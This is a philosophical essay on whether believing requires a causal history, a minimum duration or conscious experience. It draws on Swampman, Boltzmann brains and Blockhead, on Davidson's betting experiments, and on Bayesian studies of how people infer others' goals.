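In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

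Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember Davidson's house. When Swampman makes the sound "house", he doesn't mean what Davidson meant by it, or anything else, because he never learned it in circumstances that would give it meaning. Davidson concludes that Swampman has no thoughts.

It is easy to accept that Swampman's apparent memory of buying the house isn't a memory, just as a mark in the sand isn't a footprint unless a foot made it. But he might still believe, falsely, that he bought the house, as a man with a delusion might. To deny him even that false belief, Davidson has to show that nothing in Swampman's head is about houses.

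Davidson says his argument for this requires no science fiction. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson holds that all thought and language must rest on some direct historical connections of this kind. Otherwise, he says, we could never discover what other people think or mean.

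The moon example shows that causes help to fix meaning, but it is less clear that the causes must lie in the past. From his first second, Swampman is disposed to say "There's the moon" when he sees the moon and not otherwise. Davidson himself says that dispositions to respond differently to different things are central to interpretation. Most people acquire these dispositions through years of dealing with those things, and Swampman got his from lightning, but anyone who thinks that dispositions are enough will reply that this difference doesn't matter.

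Dennett's definition of a believer seems to favour this reply. If we assume on Swampman's first morning that he wants milk and thinks there is some in the fridge, we will predict his movements as well as we ever predicted Davidson's. Dennett also says, in a remark Davidson quotes, that a believer must be richly informed about the world and intimately connected with it, which sounds stricter. But Swampman's eyes and ears connect him with the world from the start, and he is as well prepared to deal with it as Davidson was.

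The story might also seem awkward for Davidson's own interpretationism. If what a fully informed interpreter could learn is all there is to learn, it is hard to see how there can be a difference that nobody can detect. The answer must be that a fully informed interpreter would know about the lightning, which is evidence that Swampman's friends lack.

In a footnote, Davidson allows that a thing created by accident could come to think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. Davidson doesn't say how much time, but his essay *First Person Authority* suggests that it might not be long. It describes two people who share no language and are left alone to learn to communicate. It doesn't matter whether the speaker uses his native tongue, because his past social situation is irrelevant. He only has to apply his sounds consistently to things that he believes the other person can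 also notice.

If Swampman spent a day with a companion, pointing at cups and chairs, he would presumably start to mean something by his words. Yet he would say "cup" as confidently in the morning as in the evening, and reach for the same object both times. On Davidson's account, he was only making a noise in the morning, which some people will find hard to believe.

The example of the walker's two rabbits suggests a more modest conclusion. Swampman's apparent thoughts about Davidson's oldest friend are probably not about that friend, because the friend had nothing to do with producing them, but Swampman may still be able to think that there is something round on the table.

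If Davidson is right about all thoughts, the complete momentary state of a system doesn't determine what it believes, since he and Swampman could share that state and differ completely in their beliefs. It also follows that a thing that formed by chance and vanished within an instant would believe nothing, because it would have no time to acquire a history. A copy of Davidson that engineers built from a scan, and that lasted only an instant, would be a harder case, because his friends and his house would have helped to shape its brain, though indirectly, through the scan.

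### A brain with neither past nor future

Saad's *Lessons from the Void* defines a Boltzmann brain, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, as a short-lived, disembodied brain that random fluctuations have assembled. Like Swampman, it has no past, but Swampman may live for decades.

Cosmologists discuss these brains because some theories imply that the universe is large enough for almost any arrangement of matter to form by chance, again and again. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so a lone brain should form much more often than a brain with a body and a planet. On such theories, nearly all the brains in the universe would be Boltzmann brains. Many physicists regard this as a reason to reject a theory. Anyone who accepted it would apparently have to conclude that she was probably a Boltzmann brain herself, in which case her memories of astronomy would be random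 and she would have no grounds for accepting the theory. (Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that this apparent trap is an illusion.)

Nobody has observed a Boltzmann brain, and we couldn't infer from the physics what one believed. Elga defines a Boltzmann brain as conscious, but notes that some people may doubt whether anything formed at random could be conscious. Saad leaves consciousness out of the definition because the physical theories predict only arrangements of matter.

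Suppose that a Boltzmann brain happens to match yours while you are looking at your brown shoes. The opening post of the online discussion *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* argues that this brain does not believe it is wearing brown shoes. The post also argues that it has no beliefs about Barack Obama, because it has no connection with him. If Obama had lost the 2008 election, your brain would now be different in partly predictable ways, but the Boltzmann brain would not. The post compares the Boltzmann brain to a scrap of paper that forms by chance with the words "BARACK OBAMA" on it. We wouldn't take those words to refer to the president, though we would if a reporter had typed them after interviewing him.

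Several commenters object that the two brains would feel the same from the inside. The author agrees, but denies that this gives their states the same content. One commenter gives the example of a true belief that some shoes are brown and a false belief that they are made of lithium. The author replies that when you have these beliefs, both are about the shoes, because you acquired your concept of those shoes by dealing with them. The author considers the matching states in the Boltzmann brain only the sort of thing that could have been beliefs.

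The commenter then asks about your beliefs about your own beliefs. The Boltzmann brain has matching states, and it also contains the states they seem to be about. So perhaps it could have beliefs about itself, even if it had none about shoes. But a causal link between two parts of a brain takes time to form, so in a brain that lasted only an instant, one state could not have produced the other.

The principle of charity also counts against attributing your beliefs to the brain. The brain has no shoes, no feet and no planet to stand on, so nearly all of those beliefs would be false. Davidson's rule forbids attributing so much error. Lewis's softer rule allows a subject the mistakes we would have made with its evidence and training, but the brain has had no training, and it has no evidence unless its present experience counts.

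Saad is mainly concerned with whether a Boltzmann brain has any experience. He considers one that matches your brain while you see a blue triangle, and asks what could make its experience one of a blue triangle. It isn't looking at one, it doesn't belong to a community whose members normally go into that state when they see one, and its state produces no suitable behaviour. Saad suggests avoiding the puzzle by denying that the brain has any experience. Perhaps an experience of blue requires an internal state that would vary with blue things under the right conditions, and the Boltzmann brain has no such state.

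Saad then sketches global interpretationism, which extends Lewis's method from Karl to the whole universe. On this view, the correct assignment of experiences is the one in the best interpretation of the entire physical world. In the version he develops, the best interpretation is simple and credits the world's inhabitants with a great deal of knowledge. It would therefore not attribute experiences to Boltzmann brains, because that would fill the universe with deluded minds. If the same principle governed belief, what you believe could depend on events billions of years before your birth. Saad admits that this is somewhat bizarre, but points out that physical laws may also operate on the whole state of the universe. His proposal shows how far an interpretationist could extend the relevant stretch of time, although he offers it mainly to rescue cosmology and not because anything about minds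 requires it.

### A glass that lasts for one second

A wine glass that formed by chance, existed for one second and disappeared before anything touched it would still have been fragile, just as a lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble. If beliefs are dispositions, it seems that a brain that lasted for one second could have beliefs in the same way.

Saad mentions a difficulty with this comparison. We can say what the glass would have done because we know what striking a glass involves. To say what the brain would have done, we have to imagine it in a body, and there are many ways to attach one. A nerve that would raise an arm in one body might move a leg or do nothing in another. Saad concludes that there is no fact about how the brain would behave if it had a body.

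In this respect the brain is more like a key than a glass. Suppose a piece of metal takes the shape of a key by chance, in a universe without locks. It has a definite weight and would bend under a definite force, but it would be odd to ask which door it opens. We could describe a lock it would fit, and a different machine in which it would work as a switch.

One could reply that the brain has the structure of a human brain, so we should imagine it in a human body with the usual connections. Cameron makes a similar allowance for paralysed people when she asks what they would do if they had a working means of expressing themselves. But a paralysed person already has a body, and we can tell from it what is missing. We choose a human body for the Boltzmann brain because we know about human beings, who may live billions of light years away and have no connection with it. Lewis could perhaps defend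 the choice, since he came to think that we should interpret Karl as a member of a kind, but he would need to explain why a brain that formed by chance belongs to our kind.

The difficulty disappears if the accident produces a whole person. Saad calls this a Boltzmann creature. It has a brain and a functioning body, and a small region of ordinary-looking surroundings forms along with it. Suppose one appears for a second in a quiet room. Its nerves already lead to its own tongue, so it would have started to say "Paris" if somebody had asked it for the capital of France and it had lasted long enough to answer. The comparison with the glass works here and shows that a creature can have a disposition without a past, a future or any occasion to act on it.

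But fragility, unlike a belief, isn't about anything. Once we know that the glass would break, we know that it is fragile. Once we know that the creature would say "Paris", we can still ask whether it would be talking about Paris, a city that had no part in producing it. Davidson could accept the comparison and still deny that the creature believes anything. The glass example therefore rebuts the view that a disposition needs time to exist, but not the view that a belief needs a past.

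### Years of conversation with a lookup table

Ned Block's string-searching machine has the opposite problem, because it supplies as much behaviour as any interpreter could want. As Cameron describes it, the machine contains a complete list of sensible conversations, which a large team of clever people wrote in advance. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and prints its next line. When the person answers, it finds all the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints a fourth.

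Block used the example to criticize a test proposed by Alan Turing, who suggested that a computer could count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Block's machine would pass, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He also imagines the machine controlling a robot, with a list that covers everything the robot might sense and do. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead.

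Nobody could build such a lookup table. If an hour's conversation had a hundred turns, and each turn allowed only ten sensible remarks, the table would contain 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe has an estimated 10^80 atoms. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what thinking is, and a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. Cameron agrees that interpretationists can't dismiss the example just because the machine is physically impossible. They hold that our concept of thought doesn't depend on what goes on inside a thinker, so they have no good reason to make it depend on what physics allows inside one.

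Christopher Peacocke's example is a human body without a brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, where Martians have stored instructions for what a typical human would do, given any history and any present stimulation. The body walks, talks and complains like anybody else. Peacocke thinks it is only a marionette.

Davidson's interpreter could record observations of either of them for forty years without finding anything wrong, and Dennett's strategy would predict their behavior as well as it predicts ours. If being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, then both have beliefs. Block and Peacocke think this refutes any view on which interpretability is enough.

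The defects that Block and Peacocke identify have little to do with time. Block objects that the causes and effects of the machine's states don't mirror those of ours. When you realise that it is Sunday and conclude that the bank is shut, one belief helps to produce the other, whereas Blockhead only moves to a later line in a stored conversation. Peacocke likewise says that the marionette and its computer have no states related in the way that everyday psychology relates belief, memory and intention. Both defects would remain if the machine talked for another decade. But an interpreter could detect a Blockhead whose stored conversations covered only one hour, because it would have nothing to say in the sixty-first minute. Her list of what it would do, made during the first minute, would already include that silence.

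Cameron considers two ways to exclude these machines by appealing to their pasts. Hanoch Ben-Yami compares Blockhead to Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane by repeating lines Cyrano whispers to him. Roxane thinks Christian is a poet, but anyone who knew where the lines came from would disagree. Cameron replies that Christian hears Cyrano and decides to repeat him, whereas Blockhead doesn't listen to its programmers and need not know they exist. She adds that some religious believers think God has planned every human thought in advance, yet don't conclude that humans never think.

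William Child suggests that Blockhead can't think about trees or people because it acquired its dispositions without having dealt with either, which is Davidson's point about Swampman. Cameron answers that the programmers must have dealt with trees and people to write sensible lines about them. We can also change the story so that the Martian computer controls the body of a newborn baby, which then seems to learn about the world for twenty years. The marionette would then have the kind of past Davidson asked for, but Cameron suspects that Peacocke would still refuse to call it a thinker.

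Dennett accepts both machines as thinkers. If the Martian computer runs only one body, he says, that person keeps a silicon brain in an unusual place. If it runs several bodies and coordinates them, the program itself has the beliefs. He defends Blockhead by imagining that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing witty replies to remarks that people might make. Wilde would still be intelligent, and Blockhead has likewise done its thinking "at a strange time". Cameron objects that Blockhead may look out of a window and remark on the beautiful sunrise, but the programmers never had that thought about that sunrise, and Blockhead wasn't there when they wrote the line.

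Cameron also accepts both machines, but she tries to explain why other people don't. When we hear about a lookup table, we imagine somebody looking things up, and a person who answered questions that way might not understand what she said. But Blockhead itself doesn't consult its table. The search happens below the level at which we attribute beliefs, and Blockhead would be no more aware of it than you are of the workings of your brain. She thinks Block encourages the mistake when he asks readers to picture a tiny Chinese speaker inside a similar robot, following a manual. The tiny person wouldn't have the robot's thoughts, but we are trying to interpret the robot, not the person inside it.

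This is a fair warning about how the examples influence us. It doesn't fully answer Block and Peacocke, because their objection about the causes and effects of the machine's states doesn't depend on picturing anyone inside it. Cameron explicitly sets aside the problem of mental causation. She also predicts that people might change their minds if they spent years with such a being, laughing at its jokes and making it angry. They might well, but Block could expect this too, because he designed his machine to behave exactly like a person. Their change of mind would be evidence of how convincing its behaviour was.

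### Content from experience

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, offers a different response to the Blockhead objection. He keeps Lewis's idea that the right interpretation of Karl is the one that makes Karl most reasonable, but adds that many of Karl's reasons come from his conscious experiences.

Suppose Karl, who has no language, steps aside when an enemy throws a rock at him. He may believe that the rock is coming towards him and want to avoid it. Or he may believe that it is flying away, want it to hit him, and think that stepping aside will magically turn it round. Both interpretations fit his movement. But Karl has a vivid experience of a rock coming towards him, which gives him a reason to believe that one is. The second interpretation is worse because it implies that he ignores this reason and also wants something unreasonable. An interpreter who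 knew about the experience could therefore choose between the two without watching how Karl responds to other rocks.

Experience has limits as a source of content. Pautz imagines that some hidden mechanism makes Karl wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells on the ground. Karl might believe that there are 167 shells and like to wave when there are 167, or he might mistakenly believe that there are 168 and like to wave when there are 168. A pile of 167 shells looks the same as a pile of 168, so his experience gives no reason to prefer either interpretation. Pautz concludes that Karl can't have beliefs about such large exact numbers until he has a language.

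Pautz describes a brain that forms by accident in empty space and goes through all the same states as Karl's brain for a whole lifetime. He thinks it would have all of Karl's experiences, because research on perception and the brain suggests that the character of pains, smells and colours depends on processing inside the head. If so, the brain sometimes has an experience of something round, and it has a reason to believe that something round is there. Citing Lewis, Pautz calls it common sense that the brain would share many of Karl's beliefs, nearly all of them false. It would not share beliefs that depend on a connection with particular things outside.

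Neither Pautz nor Saad can find a physical relation that connects a brain in the void with roundness or blue triangles. Saad treats this as a reason to doubt that the brain experiences them. Pautz is confident that it does, so he infers that being conscious of a shape isn't a physical relation. The research he relies on doesn't settle their disagreement. It shows that differences in the brain affect experience, but everyone who took part had a body and a past, so it can't show that a brain alone would be enough for experience.

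Pautz's brain also lasts for a lifetime, unlike a Boltzmann brain. When he states his theory, Pautz says that Karl's beliefs depend on his "history of conscious experiences" together with his dispositions to act. Having seen many green emeralds, for example, gives Karl a reason to think that all emeralds are green. Later, Pautz says that the theory is sensitive only to the subject's experiences and dispositions at the time in question. The difference would matter a great deal for a brain that lasted just long enough to experience one emerald. If earlier experiences count, a brain that has seen only one emerald has little reason to believe anything about the others, but its apparent memories might give it a reason if only the present counts.

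Pautz does deny that a mind could be capable of only one thought. Some philosophers think that each thought is a special experience with its own built-in content, and that any such experience could occur alone. Philip Goff and Uriah Kriegel accept the consequence that a brain could think that 68 plus 57 equals 125 without being able to think or experience anything else. Pautz argues that this thought requires concepts of numbers, which require at least the ability to experience a number of things, such as two marbles or three musical notes. This requirement is again holistic, and a brain with all of Karl's abilities would meet it even if it lasted only long enough for one thought.

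On Pautz's account, if Blockhead has no conscious experiences, it need not share the beliefs of the person it imitates. But his theory doesn't settle whether Blockhead has any. Someone unsure whether Blockhead has beliefs would have to find out whether it is conscious, which may be harder.

### How short an experience can be

If beliefs get their content from experience, a believer has to last at least as long as an experience does. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello give three reasons to think that every experience takes some minimum time. We seem to see movement itself, not just a series of positions. It is hard to imagine a person who exists for a single instant and is in intense pain. And nerve cells can't fire in an instant.

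Builes and Impagnatiello nevertheless argue that our most basic experiences are instantaneous. They ask you to imagine that you and your exact duplicate are staring at red walls in separate rooms. Immediately after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate. It seems that he was conscious at noon, because up to then nothing had happened to him that hadn't also happened to you. If the bomb had an even chance of going off, and his being conscious at noon depended on whether it was about to, then at noon it would still be a matter of chance whether he was already conscious.

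Suppose that every experience lasts at least a tenth of a second. If you are conscious at noon, and not merely because of what happens afterwards, you must be having an experience that doesn't run past noon. That experience started at least a tenth of a second earlier, so you were conscious then too. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier time would imply that you were conscious before the Big Bang. Builes and Impagnatiello conclude that we should reject the minimum duration. Their opponents could instead accept that consciousness at noon sometimes depends on what comes next, or argue that consciousness begins too gradually for the repeated steps to work, just as no single grain turns scattered sand into a heap. Builes and Impagnatiello reply that consciousness isn't vague in that way.

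Pelczar (2010), in *Must an Appearance of Succession Involve a Succession of Appearances?*, weakens the argument from movement. He imagines a being that begins life as an adult and whose first experience is of a trombone sliding down the scale. This is an experience of change, but no other experience came before it. So a single experience can present a change without being a series of experiences. Pelczar leaves open whether such an experience could have no duration.

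This dispute may matter less for belief than it seems to. If there is a minimum duration, it is probably a fraction of a second. An instant would then be too short for a belief that came from experience, but the blink of an eye might be long enough, and nobody would need the months that Kurt's interpreter spent with her diary. Most people would probably say that the duplicate believed at noon that the wall was red, which counts against making such a belief depend entirely on what happens next. It doesn't count against a dependence on the past, because the duplicate's past was just like yours.

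### What the verdicts are worth

The main views disagree about nearly every case:

| Case | If dispositions are enough | If a past is necessary, as Davidson holds | If experience supplies content, as Pautz holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman on his first day | Has most of Davidson's beliefs | Has no beliefs yet | Has many of Davidson's beliefs |
| A Boltzmann brain | No clear answer, because it has no body | Has no beliefs | May have simple beliefs about what it seems to see |
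| Blockhead, after years in a robot body | Has beliefs | May have acquired beliefs | Depends on whether it is conscious |

The claim that a complete momentary state doesn't settle what a system believes is true in general only if Davidson is right. If dispositions are enough for belief, the state settles everything except which particular people and things the beliefs are about. On Pautz's account, the answer depends on whether earlier experiences count in their own right. The claim that nothing could believe anything if it existed for only an instant also depends on which view is right. Davidson's view supports it for anything that forms by chance. A Boltzmann creature with a working body is a counterexample if dispositions are enough, and may also be one on Pautz's account if experiences can be instantaneous.

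We can't choose between these views by checking which gives the right answers, because the only evidence about the answers is what people find it natural to say. Block and Peacocke find it obvious that their machines don't think, but Dennett and Cameron don't find this obvious. Pautz finds a mind with a single thought impossible, while Goff and Kriegel find it possible. Saad argues that intuition can't settle what consciousness physically depends on, since we can conceive of it depending on the brain, the surroundings or the whole universe. Davidson invented Swampman but didn't rest his argument on the example.

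If the question is what we mean by "belief", intuitions should count for something, since how we apply a word shows what we mean by it. But people learned to apply this word to creatures that had bodies, pasts, experiences and something to do next, all at once. The word "mother" was once similar. The woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth, so nobody had to decide which role the word stood for. When doctors learned to transfer eggs from one woman to another, past usage didn't settle which of the two was the mother, and courts and legislators had to choose.

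## Experiments on choice and on people interpreting others

The Swampman thought experiment shows only what people are inclined to say about Swampman. Psychologists can study real people instead, and Davidson did so before he became known for his philosophy. In the 1950s he spent several years offering people small bets to see whether an experimenter could work out what they believed and wanted from their choices.

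He faced the same problem as in the case of Ann and Ben on their doorsteps, because a student who refuses a bet may expect to lose it, or may expect to win but not care much about the prize. Earlier experimenters avoided this problem by assuming one factor and calculating the other. Some assumed that people judge the odds correctly, and calculated how much people valued different sums of money. Others assumed that people value every cent equally, and calculated how likely people thought various events were. Davidson (2001) points out in *Essays on Actions and Events* that the same bets would support either calculation.

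The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a solution in 1926. Suppose one bet gives you $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. If you have no preference between them, you must think rain and no rain are equally likely, however much you like money or dislike kicks. An experimenter who finds such an event can use bets on it to measure how much you want other things, and then use those measurements to work out how likely you think other events are.

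### Bets on nonsense syllables

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, describe how they put Ramsey's idea into practice. They hired 19 male students for dull work such as stapling, at a dollar an hour, and then invited each to gamble with two hours' wages instead. Most students in the pilot sessions favoured one side of a coin, so the experimenters ordered dice with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. A one-cent difference in the prizes was enough to decide which syllable each of the 19 students bet on, so they apparently thought the two equally likely.

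It also helped that the syllables meant nothing. Dora's beliefs were hard to measure because everything mattered more to her when it rained, but it is difficult to see why anything should matter more to a student when ZOJ comes up. (The dice couldn't expose such a student, however, any more than bets on the weather could expose Dora.)

The experimenters then built a scale of value, assigning −1 to a loss of 4 cents and +1 to a gain of 6 cents. They offered each student a choice between losing 4 cents for certain and a bet in which he would either win 6 cents or lose some larger amount, and they varied that amount until he was indifferent. The certain loss is worth −1, so the two outcomes of the bet must also average −1, which gives the larger loss a value of −3. That loss would be 14 cents for someone who valued every cent equally, but for one student it was between 10 and 11 cents.

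By repeating this procedure, they found six amounts of money at equal steps of value, from −5 to +5. They then tested the scale. For example, a bet between the amounts worth +5 and −3 should be as attractive as one between those worth +3 and −1. Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the tests.

Of the other four, two would rather have done the stapling, and two were tense and asked for advice. Davidson and colleagues warn against treating the choice at which a student failed a test as his mistake, because the inconsistency lies in the whole set of his choices and any of them could be the mistaken one. No single choice shows what a student values, which parallels Davidson's holism about belief.

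Seven students went on to bet on a four-sided die. The experimenters now knew how much each student valued money, so they could calculate how likely he thought a particular side was to come up. Five of the seven gave consistent results. On average, those five bet as if the chance were about 21%, a little below the true 25%.

These calculations combine choices that a student made at different times, so they assume that his attitudes stayed the same. To keep them stable, the experimenters postponed most of the dice-rolling until the end, because students in the pilot sessions who won or lost several times in a row had become hopeful or gloomy and given different answers to the same offer. They also switched between three dice so that nobody would feel that a particular syllable was due. In a single session, which took a little under an hour on average, they made all the offers needed to measure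 how much a student valued money.

Eight students came back days or weeks later, and two of them came back a second time. Of 48 comparisons between earlier and later measurements, 23 matched exactly and another 19 were compatible. These results suggest fairly stable attitudes, although some measurements were so imprecise that many later results would have been compatible with them. For example, one student's first session showed only that one of his amounts was between a loss of 7 cents and a loss of 18 cents.

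The three men published the results in a 1957 book, *Decision Making*. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Davidson and Suppes also ran a second experiment, in which seven music students chose between bets with classical records as prizes. Many of their choices formed cycles like those that Afriat's test finds in a buyer's purchases. Moscati thinks the records were probably too similar.

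### How choosing changes later choices

Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith then had people choose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeat the same choices over a series of sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any winnings until the end, so people couldn't learn from success or failure. At first some people's choices were circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Simply making the choices repeatedly gradually removed these circles, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent.

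A second result surprised Davidson even more. He added up each person's choices and assumed that, of any two options, she really preferred the one she had picked more often. The circles then almost vanished. Suppose she first chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A over C in each of the next five sessions. Her total is five to one in favour of A, which removes the circle. Davidson thought that people apparently had consistent values from the start and expressed them better as time went on. But the totals don't prove this. If she had no settled preference between A and C in the first session and acquired one afterwards, her later choices would still outnumber the first. Davidson couldn't find a theory to explain the results, and he gave up experimental psychology.

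The same uncertainty arises whenever somebody gives different answers to the same offer. Davidson and Marschak (1958) observe in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people do this even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. They may have changed their minds, or they may never have been able to tell which option they preferred.

Decision theory describes a person's state at a single moment, including her dispositions, and does not account for changes of mind. In "Hempel on Explaining Action", Davidson says that the theory describes "the pattern of a person's attitudes and beliefs at a moment". Elsewhere he says that Ramsey's version restricts only what a person is disposed to choose at one time. But an experimenter can observe only one choice at a time, and comparing every pair among ten options takes 45 choices. By the last choice, the person's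 dispositions may have changed. Looking back on his earlier experiments, Davidson wrote that they had tested a theory of unchanging attitudes on people whose attitudes were evidently changing.

An interpreter who finds an inconsistency can always ask whether the person has changed their mind. In an example from *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, and then H over F. These choices are inconsistent if his preferences stayed the same throughout. A charitable interpreter will instead infer from the third choice that he has changed his mind about the first two.

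Observing more choices rules out more interpretations only if the person's attitudes have stayed the same, and this becomes harder to believe as time passes. If Cyril's interpreter can assume he changed his mind whenever a choice doesn't fit her account of what he wants, no series of choices could count against that account. Economists face the same problem with two purchases made a week apart at a fruit stall. Kurt's interpreter is better off, because people rarely change what they mean by "Es regnet" between a Saturday and a Wednesday. Davidson thinks that when we fit an explanation of one action into a larger picture of a person, we rely on this kind of general knowledge about how long various preferences and beliefs tend to last and what alters them.

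Interpreters can also explain away an inconsistency without supposing that anything has changed. Davidson describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people either $400 for certain or an even chance of $1,000. Almost everyone took the $400. When the choice was between a one-in-five chance of $400 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, almost everyone chose the chance of $1,000. The first choice implies that $400 is worth more than half as much to them as $1,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than half. But Tversky pointed out that the choices are consistent if ending up with nothing is worse for someone who could have had $400 for certain.

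Davidson came to doubt that such experiments test whether people are rational. He thought we could just as well take their rationality for granted and treat the experiments as tests of which behaviour reveals a preference. He compared this with measuring length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect our measurements before we gave up the idea that lengths can be put in order.

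In the same essay, Davidson compares desires and beliefs to the solubility of a sugar cube, and says that no single action can prove that somebody has a particular desire. He then says that desires and beliefs, "however short lived, cannot be momentary". But the point about single actions concerns proof, and Ryle's lump of sugar was soluble whether or not anyone had proved it. Davidson also allows that some desires are very brief. If a woman has a passing wish to ride on a fairground wheel, for those few moments she would, other things being equal, do whatever she thought would get her a ride.

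### Working out where a circle is going

In Davidson's experiments, an experimenter interpreted students' choices. Other psychologists have studied how people interpret others. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a box. Nearly everyone described it as a story about characters who chased, fought and hid from one another. A single frame of the film looks like a diagram, so the story must come mainly from the movement.

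Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used simpler displays to study how people arrive at such interpretations. Sixteen people watched a film of a small circle moving through a maze, after being told that it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. The film stopped at various points, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be the goal. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap.

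Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with a model based on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) is proportional to P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the alien moved. The term before it is how likely an alien with that goal would be to take the steps it took. Baker and colleagues calculate this by assuming that aliens usually take the shortest route but sometimes stray from it. They present the model as a precise form of Dennett's intentional strategy, run in reverse to infer goals from behaviour.

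The results depend heavily on how easily the alien can change its goal. Imagine a woman who takes three steps towards a station and then one step back towards a bakery. Suppose both goals were equally likely at first, and she is four times as likely to step towards her goal as away from it. If she can't change her goal, the odds are 16 to 1 that she is going to the station, a chance of about 94%. If only her latest step counts, the chance is 20%. If after each step there is a one in four chance that she picks one of the two goals afresh, it is about 56%. This is the difficulty Cyril raised, that the interpreter has to decide how strongly an old action still counts as evidence of a present desire.

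Baker and colleagues tried four versions of the model. In a second experiment, 16 other people saw each path to its end and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between each version's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| What the model assumes | Ratings during the path | Ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
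| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The alien may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The alien may visit another place on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Only the latest step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that allowed changes of goal did best in both experiments, but a model that ignored everything except the latest step did surprisingly well. On most paths through a maze with three marked goals, people learned nearly as much from one step as from the whole journey.

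When the wall had a gap, people used the alien's whole route to judge its goal. An alien heading for B would have gone straight through the gap, so when it went round the wall instead, people thought B was less likely to be its goal. At the tenth step, its latest movements fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of its earlier route. If it then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B. Under the best model, the alien had probably been heading for A or C and had changed its goal.

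People who looked back over a complete path also allowed for changes of goal. Their answers varied from point to point, whereas a model with one fixed goal has to give the same answer for every point on the path. They were willing to say that the alien had wanted one thing at the seventh step and something else a few steps later, which suggests that we ordinarily think goals can change quite quickly.

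In the model, these aliens knew the whole maze, so it inferred only their goals. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the approach to infer what someone believes, wants and perceives together. Suppose a student walks past an open café, looks round the corner at another, finds it closed and comes back to the first. We would probably conclude that she preferred the second café and thought it might be open. If we had seen only the first half of her walk, we might have thought she was going to the post office.

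*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies a similar method to statements about belief. People watched a player solve a puzzle with doors, keys and hidden objects, and judged what the player wanted and believed. The model infers combinations of goals, beliefs and plans that would explain the player's moves, and uses them to evaluate statements about the player's beliefs. It always infers beliefs together with goals and plans, as holism would lead us to expect.

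### Judgements from a few seconds

Some research suggests that a real interpreter needs very little time. In 1993, Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal showed people silent video clips of college teachers, totaling less than half a minute per teacher. The viewers' ratings predicted how the teachers' own students would rate them at the end of the term, even when the clips totaled only a few seconds.

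These findings are evidence that interpreters don't always need to watch someone for long. But even a few seconds of film covers more than a single moment, and the viewers were rating qualities such as warmth and confidence, which may show in almost everything a teacher does. They were not trying to identify one of the teacher's specific beliefs, such as that the exam was on Friday, and a minute of film with sound would probably be more useful for that than a whole term of silent film.

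A chewed pencil is a stronger example, because it doesn't move at all. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* points out that someone who finds one may infer that its owner was anxious, just as an open door may suggest that somebody left in a hurry. The study's model of these judgements first reconstructs what the person did from the traces left behind, then infers what state of mind would have led to it. This model matched people's judgements better than one that linked the traces directly to states of mind.

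The pencil is informative because it carries a record of what happened to it. In Baker's mazes, the circle also left a trail, so even a still picture of the screen showed the route it had taken. The photograph of the woman with her arm in the air contains no such record of her earlier movements.

An interpreter also needs to know how to read the record. Tooth marks on a pencil wouldn't suggest nervousness to someone who had never seen a nervous person chew one. The people who watched the circle already knew that it was trying to get somewhere, and they had only three possible destinations to choose from. So a real interpreter can sometimes tell a lot from a snapshot, but only by adding what she has learned from other people at other times. That knowledge may make her badly wrong about a creature that behaves differently from those people, such as one that chews pencils when it is happy.

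### Checking whether an interpretation is right

Ambady and Rosenthal could compare their viewers' ratings with those of students who had known the teachers for a whole term. This is a reasonable test of a first impression, but the students were also interpreting the teachers. Baker and colleagues had nothing to compare their viewers' ratings with, because the experimenters had drawn the paths and the circles had no goals. The correlation of 0.97 shows how well their model predicts what people will say about a circle, not whether what people say is true.

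An experimenter could test accuracy better by filming real people as they walk somewhere and asking them where they were going, although this relies on what they say about themselves. Someone who thinks that desires are inner states will treat a walker's answer as a report of one, while an interpretationist will treat it as more behaviour to interpret, though usually very informative behaviour. Both would expect the same accuracy from the viewers.

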